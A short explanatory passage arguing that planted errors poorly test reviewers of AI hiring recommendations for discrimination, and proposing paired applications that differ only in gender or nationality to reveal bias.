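Planted errors are a poor test for discrimination, because no single choice between two decent applicants is clearly wrong. A company could instead give different reviewers the same application and AI recommendation, changing only the applicant's gender or nationality. If reviewers choose the man's version more often than the woman's, they are letting bias through, even if they catch every planted error.
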